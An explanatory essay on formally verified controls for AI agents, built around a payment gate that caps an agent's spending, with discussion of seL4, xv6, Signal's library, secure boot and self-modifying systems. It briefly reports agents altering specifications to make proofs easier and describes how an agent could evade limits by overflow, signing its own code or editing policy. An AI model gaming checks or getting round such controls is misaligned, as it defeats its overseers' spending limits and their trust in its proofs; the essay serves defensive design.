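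Holding the password in the gate also means that no payments can go through if the gate crashes, because no one else can make them. If the agent holds the password and only asks the gate for approval, the agent's own software has to treat silence as a refusal, and a programmer who wants to avoid interruptions may make it treat silence as approval instead. Dobrin and Chmiel's checkpoints, which refuse consequential actions after a long enough loss of contact, are designed for this case. Some systems, such as the water pump, also need a safe backup for when the agent kernel is unavailable.

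The last requirement is that nothing relevant changes between the check and the action, as it did in the double payment. A similar problem arises if the gate approves a payment of 5 but leaves the agent to send it, since the agent could then send 500. The gate should therefore make the payment itself, using the amount it checked, and update the record in the same indivisible step. For tools that start other programs, Zou and colleagues add limits in the operating-system kernel, because a tool that looked harmless when the agent kernel approved it may start a harmful program.

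Nucleus uses the programming language to ensure that checks come before actions. Its procedures for writing files, fetching web pages and running commands require a value that only a successful check can create. If a programmer forgets the check, the code does not compile. A test confirms that attempts to forge the value also fail to compile. This makes the check almost impossible to skip by accident, but it does not show that the check is correct.

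However, it works only for code that uses those procedures. Nucleus's own list of gaps includes 146 places where the software calls the file system, the network or other programs directly. These calls still go through a permission check, but the compiler does not enforce it, so a programming error could let one through unchecked. The main interface also has a method that returns weaker tools that check permissions but skip the proof obligations. The developers have published both gaps and are working on the first.

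## How much of the system beneath the agent has been proved

The payment gate keeps *spent* in memory, and its proof assumes that nothing else writes there, that the processor subtracts correctly and that the compiler has translated the comparison faithfully. If the gate holds the bank password, its owner also relies on the agent's other programs being unable to read it. The operating-system kernel, the compiler and the hardware must ensure all of this. If one of them fails, the agent can overspend even though the gate's proof is correct.

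The best-known proof about these lower layers concerns seL4. In 2026, researchers used AI agents to produce one proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system, and another about the encryption library in the messaging app Signal.

### The chain of proofs about seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that does only the work that needs full control of the machine and leaves the rest, such as most drivers, to ordinary programs. The proof about it connects four descriptions of the system:

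- The security properties are integrity, meaning that nobody can change data without permission, and confidentiality, meaning that nobody can read it without permission.
- The abstract specification describes what seL4 does in response to each request. It implies both properties.
- The C code does only what the abstract specification allows. This is a refinement proof, like the one that connected the payment gate's program to its simple model.
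- The binary, the machine code that the processor runs, behaves as the C code does.

If the gate and the agent's programs ran on seL4, integrity would protect *spent* and confidentiality would protect the password. Both properties depend on the permissions an engineer sets. If the engineer mistakenly gives the agent's program access to the gate's memory, seL4 will allow it, as its specification requires.

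In 2009, the team had proved only that the C code matched its specification. Users still had to trust the compiler and the linker, the tool that joins the compiled pieces into one program. Trustworthy Systems later removed the need for that trust by using an automatic tool to verify the compiled code, at moderate levels of optimisation. This step relies on four verification tools, so it depends on more software being correct than the earlier steps do, which use only Isabelle.

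The proof also rules out whole classes of common mistakes, because code containing them would not match the specification. For example, seL4 has no buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and its arithmetic never overflows. These results cover only seL4's own code, so the faulty 8-bit gate would still approve the payment of 200 if it ran on seL4.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

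The team published its assumptions, and each one corresponds to a way in which the gate could fail:

| Part of the system | What the proof assumes | What could happen to the gate otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 600 lines, mostly for entering and leaving seL4 and for controlling hardware, are correct | A password left in a register reaches the agent's program |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines put the system into a correct initial state | The agent's program starts with access to the gate's memory |
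| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly | The processor uses an outdated entry and lets a program reach memory that it should no longer see |
| Devices with direct memory access | There are none, or they behave properly | A network card overwrites *spent* |
| Processor and memory | They work as specified, and nobody has tampered with them | The processor miscalculates 100 − *spent* |
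| Timing | Confidentiality covers only the channels in the model, which leaves out timing | The agent infers something about the password from how long an operation takes |

The assumption about devices matters especially for an agent kernel, because a gate has to communicate with a bank. Most devices can reach memory only through the processor, which enforces seL4's permissions. A device with direct memory access, such as a typical network card, reads and writes memory without going through the processor. Trustworthy Systems says that somebody must verify the drivers for such devices for the proof to carry over. When it wrote this, the team was working on removing the assumption by using a hardware unit in Arm chips.

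The team verified how seL4 separates programs using virtual memory, the mechanism that gives each program its own view of memory. But virtual memory also affects how seL4 reaches its own data. The proof treats memory as behaving normally while seL4 runs, and the team justified this by working out which conditions were necessary and proving them. No tool checked that the list was complete, so the team concedes that there is "potential for human error".

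Trustworthy Systems thought these specific assumptions could eventually be removed. Other groups had verified compilers, assembly code and low-level hardware management, and the team had proved an earlier version of its start-up code correct. It thought the hard part would be combining all of this work in a single framework.

### Starting from the bytes

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), by M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT, comes close to that goal for a different system. They verified xv6, a Unix-like system that students study and extend. It was not designed with verification in mind. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions.

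Their theorem applies to the files that the build produces. It assumes that the computer's memory contains exactly the bytes of the compiled operating-system kernel each time it starts, and that its disk contains exactly the bytes of the supplied disk image at the first start. Under these assumptions, every possible run of the modelled machine preserves the operating-system kernel's invariants, however the processor cores, devices and interrupts interleave, and even if the power fails halfway through an instruction.

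The theorem is about particular bytes, so it holds regardless of which compiler produced them or whether that compiler has faults. Assembly and start-up code need no separate assumption because they are part of the same bytes. The hardware model includes address translation, outdated entries in the instruction cache and a disk controller with direct memory access. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore had to prove several of the assumptions in seL4's list.

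They derive four results from the theorem:

- The operating-system kernel never fails an internal check, frees the same memory twice or jumps to an arbitrary address.
- No user program can corrupt the operating-system kernel's memory.
- The file system stays consistent if the power fails during any combination of system calls.
- The operating-system kernel never uses the hardware in a way the hardware's specification leaves undefined.

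The result about the file system does not by itself stop the payment gate from overspending after a power failure. A gate that has to survive a power failure must store *spent* on the disk. Suppose it pays 60, and the power fails before it records the payment. After the restart, the file system is consistent but *spent* is still 0, so the gate will approve another 100. The gate should record the 60 first and then pay. A failure between the two steps would then leave the owner with 60 less to spend, which is inconvenient but safe. The invariant would have to change from *paid* = *spent* to *paid* ≤ *spent*.

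The proof still depends on the hardware model. The model of the processor core comes from RISC-V International, which is responsible for the RISC-V standard, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote the models of shared memory and devices. Shared memory is complicated because modern processors may carry out reads and writes in a different order from the program. The model allows some kinds of reordering, and the theorem doesn't cover processors that allow more. The proof work also exposed a bug in the official model of the core.

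The same work found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash the operating-system kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed them before completing the proof and made a few other small changes, such as disabling unsafe code that students use for debugging.

### How a proof handles two requests at once

A lock would stop the payment gate from approving two requests for 60 at once, but somebody has to prove that the lock works. The same problem arises throughout xv6 because several cores share its memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich use concurrent separation logic, in which a proof may use a piece of memory only if it has ownership of that memory.

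The statement *a* ↦ *v* means that address *a* contains the value *v* and that no other thread owns that address. While a thread owns *spent*, its proof can assume that only that thread's code changes the value.

Suppose that the gate's lock is at address *l*, and that it contains 0 when free and 1 when a request holds it. The lock protects a statement *P*. For the gate, *P* says that the owner of the lock also owns *spent*, that *paid* = *spent*, and that *spent* ≤ 100. The program does not store *paid*, so in the proof it is "ghost state", which exists only in the specifications and proofs. The lock's invariant is:

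∃*v*. *l* ↦ *v* ∗ ((*v* = 0 ∗ *P*) ∨ (*v* = 1))

The symbol ∗ means "and", with the condition that the two sides own separate things. The formula means that the lock contains either 0, in which case *P* is stored with it, or 1, in which case some request has taken *P* away.

To acquire the lock, a request runs a single instruction that writes 1 and returns the previous value. If the previous value was 1, another request has the lock, so this one gets nothing and tries again. If it was 0, the request now owns *P*. The two requests for 60 then proceed as follows:

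1. Request A acquires the lock and reads *spent* as 0.
2. A pays 60. For a moment, *paid* is 60 and *spent* is 0, so *P* is false. No other request can rely on *P*, because A has it.
3. A stores 60 in *spent*. To release the lock, its proof has to hand back *P*, so it must show that the two numbers match again.
4. Request B acquires the lock and reads *spent* as 60. Only 40 remains, so the gate refuses.

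The proof about A does not refer to B or cover how their instructions might interleave. A general result, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich call an adequacy theorem, then turns all such proofs into a statement about every run of the modelled machine. The theorem also requires the proof to show that its invariants can hold on the machine. This guards against one kind of empty specification, where a procedure requires its caller to own the same address twice.

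Ownership also protects the operating-system kernel's code. In the proof, all cores share ownership of that code, which lets them read instructions but not overwrite them. No function that changed the code could therefore be proved safe. This is a mathematical version of Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof, provided the machine behaves like the model.

### Running a program that nobody has verified

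For an agent, the most useful part of the xv6 result is the one about user programs, because it covers every program. Moon and Varshney let the agent request any action, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich similarly let a program run any instructions. Whatever the program does, it cannot corrupt the operating-system kernel's memory, and it can re-enter that kernel only through the trap handler, the code that receives system calls and interrupts.

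Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved a theorem about what appears on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print only those words or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the command. This required proofs about the shell and other user programs as well. Two cases show how the theorem treats code that nobody has proved:

| What the user does | Until the next restart | After the restart |
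|---|---|---|
| Runs an unverified program in the sandbox | The program may print anything, but cannot change any file except through those already open when it started | The system behaves exactly as specified |
| Overwrites the file that contains the shell | The system may print anything | The system may still print anything |

In both cases, the operating-system kernel's invariants still hold. The sandbox also ensures that the damage will not outlast a restart. An agent could write and run a script there but could not replace the gate's program on the disk, unless someone had left that file open for it.

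That is still not enough for a payment gate, because the isolation result protects the operating-system kernel's memory and the gate would be an ordinary program. The gate's owner would also have to prove a theorem about the gate itself, using the specifications of the system calls, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for the shell.

They also list non-interference, which means that one process cannot leak data to another or observe information from it, among the properties they have not proved. Without it, the theorem does not rule out the agent's program learning the bank password from the gate. seL4's confidentiality proof covers such leaks, except those through timing.

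The theorem doesn't cover liveness either. A liveness property says that something will eventually happen, such as every process continuing to make progress. Without one, the theorem would also hold for a system that never printed anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it prints, which is a sensible test but not a proof. A safety proof is enough to show that a payment gate keeps to its spending limit, because a gate that stalls spends no money. But the gate for the village's water pump has to start the backup within the hour, and a safety proof alone would not show that the operating system ever runs the gate.

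A more basic problem is that the modelled machine has serial ports, a disk and an interrupt controller, but no network card. Somebody would have to model a network card and verify its driver before a gate on this system could reach a bank over the internet.

### Signal's encryption library

xv6 is a teaching system, so its proof does not protect many people directly. Google DeepMind chose a much more widely used target. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified parts of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol.

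Their proofs cover two parts of it, the handshake and the Triple Ratchet. In the handshake, two people establish a shared secret, even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys during a conversation. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved properties including forward secrecy, which protects earlier messages if somebody steals the current keys, and post-compromise security, which protects later messages once the thief has lost access.

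As with xv6, the proof is about machine code, here for 64-bit Arm processors. According to *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* in Tom's Hardware, about 1.2 million lines of the proof concern the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million lines connect it to the instructions in the compiled library. The web description of Google DeepMind's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million", so Google DeepMind counts the lines in more than one way. The exact total matters little because the proofs are checked by Lean's proof checker rather than by people.

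People have to read the part that the proof assumes to be correct, which is the specifications and the description of how Arm instructions work. Chaudhuri and colleagues put it at about 26,000 lines, nearly four times the length of xv6's operating-system kernel. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that experts reviewed every specification. AI agents also audited the work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. This saves a lot of reading, but the agents then helped decide what people looked at. A more important safeguard is that Lean must check each proof against the specification that people have approved.

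The researchers tested the system by putting two old, real bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. That is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, since such an attempt can fail because the prover is not good enough. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes *Wired* as reporting that the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered.

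The result leaves large gaps both below and around the library. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that the proof represents low-level cryptographic components only by contracts, which state what the components should do, and by assumptions about them. Other work may fill part of the gap below the library. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that has verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. But that proof covers only the portable version, not the faster versions for processors with special instructions. It also uses Verus on Rust source code, whereas Google DeepMind's proof uses Lean on machine code, so joining the two would take more work.

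The other gap is the operating system. The researchers wrote a formal description of how Linux processes and system calls behave, and the proof assumes that description is accurate. If Linux let another program read the library's memory, the keys could leak without contradicting anything proved in Lean. Tom's Hardware gives a similar example at the app level, where somebody could add code that copies the messages and the encryption would still work as proved.

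### What the proofs cost

The three projects reached machine code by different means:

| | seL4 | xv6 | Signal's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code covered | The microkernel, except about 600 lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of start-up code | All 6,657 lines of the operating-system kernel, plus the shell and several commands | The handshake and the Triple Ratchet |
| Proof | Isabelle, with automatic tools for the last step | About 1.6 million lines of Rocq, mostly by AI agents | About 6.5 million lines of Lean, by AI agents |
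| Time | First proof finished in 2009 after years of work | 102 days, including the framework | Four weeks |
| Lowest level | Binary | Binary, on a model of the steps within each instruction | Binary, on a model of Arm instructions and Linux |
| Main assumptions | Those listed earlier for assembly, start-up, caches, devices and hardware | The models of the processor, shared memory and devices | The Arm model, Linux, and the low-level cryptographic components |
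| Main properties missing | Freedom from leaks through timing | Liveness and non-interference | Security of the rest of the app |

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for every line of code. De Millo and his coauthors imagined a proof with only 67 lines per line of code and said nobody would ever read it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say nobody has to read their xv6 proof because Rocq checks it, and they count this as a benefit of using agents. They say this much detail would have been prohibitive to write by hand.

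Tom's Hardware reports that seL4 took twenty years to prove and that CompCert, a verified C compiler, took six. The seL4 figure is probably person-years of labour rather than calendar time, so it is not directly comparable with 102 days. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents moved CompCert to Lean in six weeks. This is not directly comparable with the original six years either, because the agents worked from a finished proof that CompCert's original developers had to discover.

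Even with these reservations, the reduction in effort is large, but the reported times leave out some of the work. CryptoProver needed only hours for each library, but somebody first has to supply the contracts and a trusted collection of mathematical facts. A proof of curve25519-dalek already existed, so to keep the agents from copying it, the system ran them in a sandbox without that proof and checked that they had not recovered one from the project's history.

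UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, says that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work also made the analysis faster. Google DeepMind charged Signal nothing and did not disclose what the project cost. The computing for those four weeks may therefore have been very expensive, and a smaller organisation might not be able to repeat the work.

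Both projects that relied on agents still needed experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework and were closely involved in writing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper, which is already long. Tom's Hardware quotes the Signal researchers as saying that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". They found that writing specifications for real code also tested how well the published literature described the protocol.

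For an agent kernel, this division of labour is fairly encouraging. A limit of 100 is much easier to specify than post-compromise security, and the gate's code is much shorter than xv6's. It would be harder to specify what the gate requires from the operating system, the bank's software and the network. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that Chaudhuri told *Wired* there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

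The xv6 proof is also limited to one exact sequence of bytes. Changing one line of C can shift the addresses of many instructions and break many proofs at once, although Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents could repair them with little help.

### What a payment gate would run on

Agents typically run on Linux servers, often in containers, which separate programs that share one operating-system kernel, or in virtual machines, which each have their own kernel. Moon and Varshney's verified loop runs as Python, so a gate built the same way would depend on the Python interpreter, on Linux, and usually on a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. The proofs about seL4, xv6 and Signal's library cover none of these.

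Verifying Linux in the same way as xv6 looks impractical for now. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, so at 240 lines of proof per line of code, the proof would run to billions of lines. A single server uses only a fraction of that code, but even that fraction is far larger than xv6.

A more realistic approach is to stop relying on Linux to separate the agent from the gate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich mention earlier proofs about hypervisors, which can be much smaller than Linux. A verified hypervisor could run the agent in one virtual machine with all of Linux, and the gate in another with a much smaller system. If the hypervisor's proof covered both integrity and confidentiality, an agent that took complete control of its Linux still could not change *spent* or read the password.

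An owner who rents a server usually cannot choose the hypervisor. They would have to find a cloud provider that runs a verified one, and use attestation to confirm that the machine had loaded the verified version. The proof would also have to cover the provider's processors and network cards, which are more complicated than the ones in the xv6 model.

The owner could instead put the gate on a separate computer, with only a network connection to the agent. The agent's programs would then share no memory with the gate, so the owner would no longer need a proof that an operating system or hypervisor keeps the two apart. The gate would still need correct network software, because the agent chooses the messages it receives. A fault in the code that reads those messages could give the agent control of the gate's computer before the comparison with 100 − *spent* ran.

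## Whether a kernel should stay fixed once it is verified

A proof covers only the exact program that was verified. Suppose the payment gate's owner has proved that the gate never pays out more than 100. A programmer then replaces the test *r* ≤ 100 − *spent* with *spent* + *r* ≤ 100 because it looks tidier. With 8-bit numbers, this change brings back the fault that let the agent spend 290. The theorem is still true of the old program, but it doesn't apply to the one now running.

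The simplest way to keep a verified kernel's guarantee is to leave its code unchanged, which also satisfies Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. The theorem about xv6 in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* assumes that the verified bytes are in memory every time the machine starts, so someone must ensure this by means other than the proof.

### How engineers keep code fixed

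Engineers first need a record of which program the proof is about. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The owner can hash the verified gate, keep the result and compare it with the hash of any later copy. A match shows that the two files are the same, but not that the machine is running that file.

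Secure boot addresses this at start-up. A computer starts in stages, each loading the next. The maker builds the first stage into the chip, where nobody can alter it, along with a public key. This stage checks that the next one has a digital signature made with the matching private key before running it. Each later stage does the same, up to the operating-system kernel and the gate, and the machine stops if a check fails. A successful start shows that somebody with the private key approved all of this code, but they may have approved a version that nobody had proved. An old version with a known fault also still has a valid signature, so many machines store a version counter that can only go up, and refuse anything older.

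Measured boot keeps a record of what the machine loads and does not block anything. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to a security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the chip's register. It can only have the chip combine the old value with a new hash:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

The final value therefore depends on every stage and on their order. A malicious program that loads late cannot erase the evidence that it loaded, because it would need to find an input that produces the expected value.

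Attestation lets someone elsewhere examine this record. A bank, for example, could require attestation before accepting payments from the gate. The bank sends a random number, and the security chip signs that number together with the register's value, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The bank checks the signature and compares the value with the one for the verified gate. Because the number is new each time, the machine cannot reuse an old answer. The bank still has to trust the chip's maker, who vouches for the key. It also needs to know that the answer comes from the machine it is talking to, so the gate should create a key for the connection and have the chip sign that key too.

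Attestation normally covers only what the machine loaded, so the code also needs protection while it runs. The operating-system kernel can make each page of memory either writable or executable, but never both. An attacker who can write to memory then cannot alter the gate's instructions or add new ones, but may still be able to alter data that controls which existing instructions run next, unless a proof rules out such writes.

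The rule about memory also gives less protection to programs in interpreted languages. Moon and Varshney's verified loop runs as Python. The processor executes the Python interpreter's instructions, and the interpreter reads the loop as data, so the rule would protect the interpreter's instructions but not the loop.

A processor can run instructions that differ from the correct ones in memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that after xv6 loaded a new program, the processor could still execute leftover instructions from an earlier one, because xv6 did not clear the processor's instruction cache.

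#### Who holds the keys

Secure boot is only as trustworthy as the people who can sign code. If the agent could sign code, it could write a gate with no limit, sign it and restart the machine, and every start-up check would pass. Keeping the private key inside a secure device does not prevent this if the agent can ask the device to sign code. The agent must therefore have no access to the signing system, and requiring two people to approve each signature is safer.

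Those people often work for the device's maker, the software's developer or a cloud provider. They can then replace the gate without asking its owner, and so can anyone who steals the key from them. An owner who holds the key avoids this, but may lose it or be talked into signing something they do not understand. In either case, whoever holds the key is part of the trusted computing base.

A machine can also do without a signing key. The maker stores the hash of the one permitted kernel in write-once memory, and the machine boots only a kernel that matches it. This stops attackers from replacing the kernel, but it also stops anyone from repairing it.

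### What freezing leaves in place

The main argument against freezing a kernel is that it preserves mistakes as well as proofs. In the earlier example, a shop refunded 40, but the gate did not let the agent spend that money again. If the owner notices this only after freezing the gate, they cannot fix it.

Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Towards the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an AI agent to confirm that all the work was complete, and it replied that crash safety was not. The theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, rather than with the disk as the power failure had left it. The agents had noted this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. If the researchers had frozen xv6 before asking, its machine-checked theorem would not have shown whether files survive a power failure.

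Hardware faults can appear even later. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a fault in many processors that let an ordinary program read the operating-system kernel's memory. Nobody could recall all those chips, so developers changed how operating-system kernels arrange memory. A frozen operating-system kernel would have continued to leak passwords even if it had been verified, because the proof would have assumed a processor without the fault.

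The gate's surroundings change too. The bank may require a new message format, or the village may buy a larger pump, so the figures in the old certificate no longer apply.

An owner can respond to such discoveries in several ways:

- never change the program, and retire it if a serious fault appears;
- change it only after a proof checker outside the system has accepted a proof about the new version;
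- let the system replace itself whenever it proves that the replacement is safe.

Never changing a program makes the most sense when it is very small and has a stable specification, like the first stage of secure boot. It may be acceptable for a payment gate, because the owner can switch it off and pay by hand until a new one is ready. It is harder to justify for the village's pump controller, which has to stay in use until the village has a replacement.

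### Changing the policy without changing the code

Many changes need no new code. If the gate reads its limit and its list of approved shops from a separate policy, the owner can raise the limit to 200 or add a shop without changing the program. The proof then has to show that each payment obeys the policy in force when the gate makes it, whatever that policy is.

Changing the policy is therefore another kind of step, with its own proof obligation. Suppose the agent has spent 80 and the owner lowers the limit from 100 to 50. The gate now compares each request with 50 − 80, which wraps around to 226 in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic, so a request for 200 passes. The original proof relied on *spent* never being more than the limit, and lowering the limit can make that false. The gate should refuse every payment while *spent* is above the limit, and the proof has to cover that case.

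The theorem is also weaker than before, because it guarantees only that payments stay within whatever limit is in force. An agent that could edit the policy could set the limit to a million without changing the verified code. Policy changes therefore need their own check, especially if AI agents write them.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a tool for this. It checks rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a language for short conditions such as whether a program may run on a company's servers. The tool translates a rule into logic and passes it to Z3, the theorem prover that Dobrin and Chmiel also used. Z3 searches for an input that would make a statement false. If it proves that none exists, the statement holds for every input.

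One of Google's examples concerns ports, the numbers that identify services on a computer. Web servers normally use port 80, or port 443 for encrypted traffic. The original rule allows both, but only in production, the live system that customers use:

(production and port = 80) or (production and port = 443)

An AI agent might shorten this to:

production and port = 80 or port = 443

In CEL, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the shorter rule allows port 443 everywhere. The tool reports a violation and gives port 443 outside production as a case where the two rules differ. Once somebody puts brackets around the two ports, it reports that the rules are equivalent. Ordinary tests could easily miss the error. A developer who tried both ports in production but only port 80 elsewhere would get the same answers from both rules.

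In another example, an engineer specifies that every request's port should be at most 80 or above 1024. The tool returns port 81 as a counterexample.

An equivalence check doesn't help when the owner wants to change what the rule means, and it would preserve any mistake in the old rule. Developers can instead write invariants that every version of a policy must satisfy. In Google's example, the policy must refuse any request that has no approval and does not come from an administrator. The policy breaks this invariant because its first line admits privileged programs to production before a later line checks for approval, and the tool produces a request that gets through. The payment gate's owner could similarly require that no policy allow a total above 500, then let an AI agent adjust the limit below that, provided the agent cannot edit the invariant.

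The tool does not always give a definite answer, although Google promises "mathematical certainty". If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the tool cannot interpret, it reports "Inconclusive" to avoid a false alarm. The owner should treat that result as a refusal, since the policy may still contain a real error. The tool also limits how deeply it examines nested data, to keep checks from running forever. The announcement gives no figures for how often real policies get a definite answer.

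### A new proof for each new version

Other changes require new code, such as making the gate give refunds. A developer or an AI agent writes the new version and its proof. A proof checker on a machine that the agent cannot reach then checks the code and proof against the approved specification, and the key holders sign the new version.

The developer must prove that the invariant holds for the state that the new version inherits. The original gate started with *paid* and *spent* both at 0, but its replacement starts when the agent may already have spent 90. If updates reset *spent* to 0, the agent could spend another 100 after each update.

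The seL4 team has the longest record of what such changes cost. During the original project, it found that the effort depended heavily on what a change affected:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Low, and roughly proportional to the change |
| A system call that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
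| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months to design and write | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The permissions in the last row took a lot of work because seL4 creates and deletes them while it runs, which broke properties that much of the existing proof relied on. Repairing the proof took about 17% of the original proof effort.

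In a post to the seL4 mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote that the team had updated the proofs continually since 2009. Most changes to the code were made to add features, simplify interfaces or improve performance. Fixing bugs, normally a common reason to change software, was not a reason for changing the verified code. He called the work significant but sustainable, and said that predicting the effort was "a bit of a black art" because a change to something central can invalidate much of the proof.

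Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* lists 200,000 lines of seL4 proofs in 2009 and about 500,000 in 2015. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) gives a total of a million. Much of this growth came from new proofs, including those for security properties and for versions on other processors, so it does not measure maintenance alone.

Klein and Kolanski describe an automatic system that rechecks the proofs after every change and records which version of the proof applies to which version of the code. A key holder needs this record to know whether the proof applies to the program they are about to sign. Klein and Kolanski conclude that maintaining proofs is commercially viable, though their company's business depends on it.

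A proof can also stop working when nobody has changed the program. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for secure memory operations that he had proved correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a programming language for high-integrity software. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover could no longer prove it. SPARK's prover searches for much of the proof automatically, and a new version may search differently and miss a proof that the old one found.

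Ochem expected to spend several days repairing the proof. An AI agent did it in about an hour, most of which was spent running the prover, and then simplified the proof so that the prover's time limit could be cut from 600 seconds to 120. This is one small case, and Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the tools. But it shows that a proof can still need work after the program is frozen, because the prover may change. The owner could keep the old prover too, but would then miss any urgent fixes to it.

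The xv6 project provides more evidence that AI agents reduce the work of such repairs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that each time they changed the source code, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Their changes were mostly small fixes, so they can't be fairly compared with seL4's new permissions, which took a person-year. Early on, they kept specifications and proofs in the same files, and agents changed the specifications to make the proofs easier.

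Cheaper repairs weaken the economic argument for freezing a program, but the security argument remains. An attacker may try to use any mechanism that lets the owner install a new gate. The owner has to weigh this risk against the harm from a mistake that nobody can repair. For a payment gate whose list of tools and shops keeps changing, I expect mistakes in the specification to be more common than attacks through the update mechanism, which favours allowing updates.

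### A system that approves its own replacement

The remaining option is to let the system judge its own changes. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary method for solving problems, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which gives a numerical value to its future success. It then works as follows:

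1. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite and continues with the new code.

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so a rewrite has to be better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources.

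A Gödel machine has to prove only that a change to its code would increase its utility, so any safety property has to be part of the utility function. If that function counted only completed purchases, the machine would delete a spending limit as soon as it could prove that doing so would lead to more purchases.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof takes too long to find. He thinks this should not worry anyone because people could not do much without a proof either. But engineers often accept changes on weaker evidence, and they can accept one step in particular that the machine cannot prove.

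#### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Let T be the axioms and rules that a system uses in its proofs, and let φ be any statement. Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ itself. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
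2. Add "not φ" to T as an extra axiom. The larger theory proves "T does not prove φ", because otherwise φ would be true.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "not φ" causes no contradiction. The larger theory can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the larger theory must be inconsistent. Since "not φ" contradicts T, T proves φ.

Suppose gate A may install a replacement only if T proves the replacement safe, and gate B is a candidate. If B only compares requests with a limit, A can prove B safe from its code. The difficulty arises if B can also install replacements by the same rule. A must then prove that any program C that B might install is safe. B would install C only if T proves "C is safe", so A must be able to infer from the existence of that proof that C is in fact safe.

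By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves this program safe, then it is safe" only for programs that T already proves safe. A cannot examine every program that B might install, so it needs this implication for all of them at once. If T proved the same kind of implication for every statement, including 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1. So A cannot approve B in this way, even though B follows the same rule as A. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for provers with limited time and memory, so a real computer's finite resources do not by themselves avoid the problem.

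Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called this the Löbian obstacle. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a repeating pattern like floor tiles.

#### Partial answers

One way around the obstacle is to give each version a weaker theory than the one before. A stronger theory can include the axiom that whatever T proves is true, so a gate that uses it can approve a replacement that uses T. With 50 such theories stacked above T, the gate could approve 50 replacements in a row. That might cover decades of updates to a payment gate. This method is less satisfactory for a system meant to improve itself, because each version can prove less than its predecessor.

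In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares consider a harder form of the problem, in which later versions are far more intelligent than the one that approves them. The earlier version cannot work out in advance what its successor will do, so it has to reason about the successor's behavior in more general terms.

Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, so Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask in *Understanding Trust* when such an agent would have no reason to modify itself. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which roughly means that each agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

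Their simplest result is about an agent that chooses its whole plan at once. The result assumes that the agent's success depends only on how it behaves, not on how its code works. For every plan that includes self-modification, another plan leads to the same behaviour without it. The two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The assumption would fail if, for example, a shop gave discounts only to agents whose code contained no spending limit.

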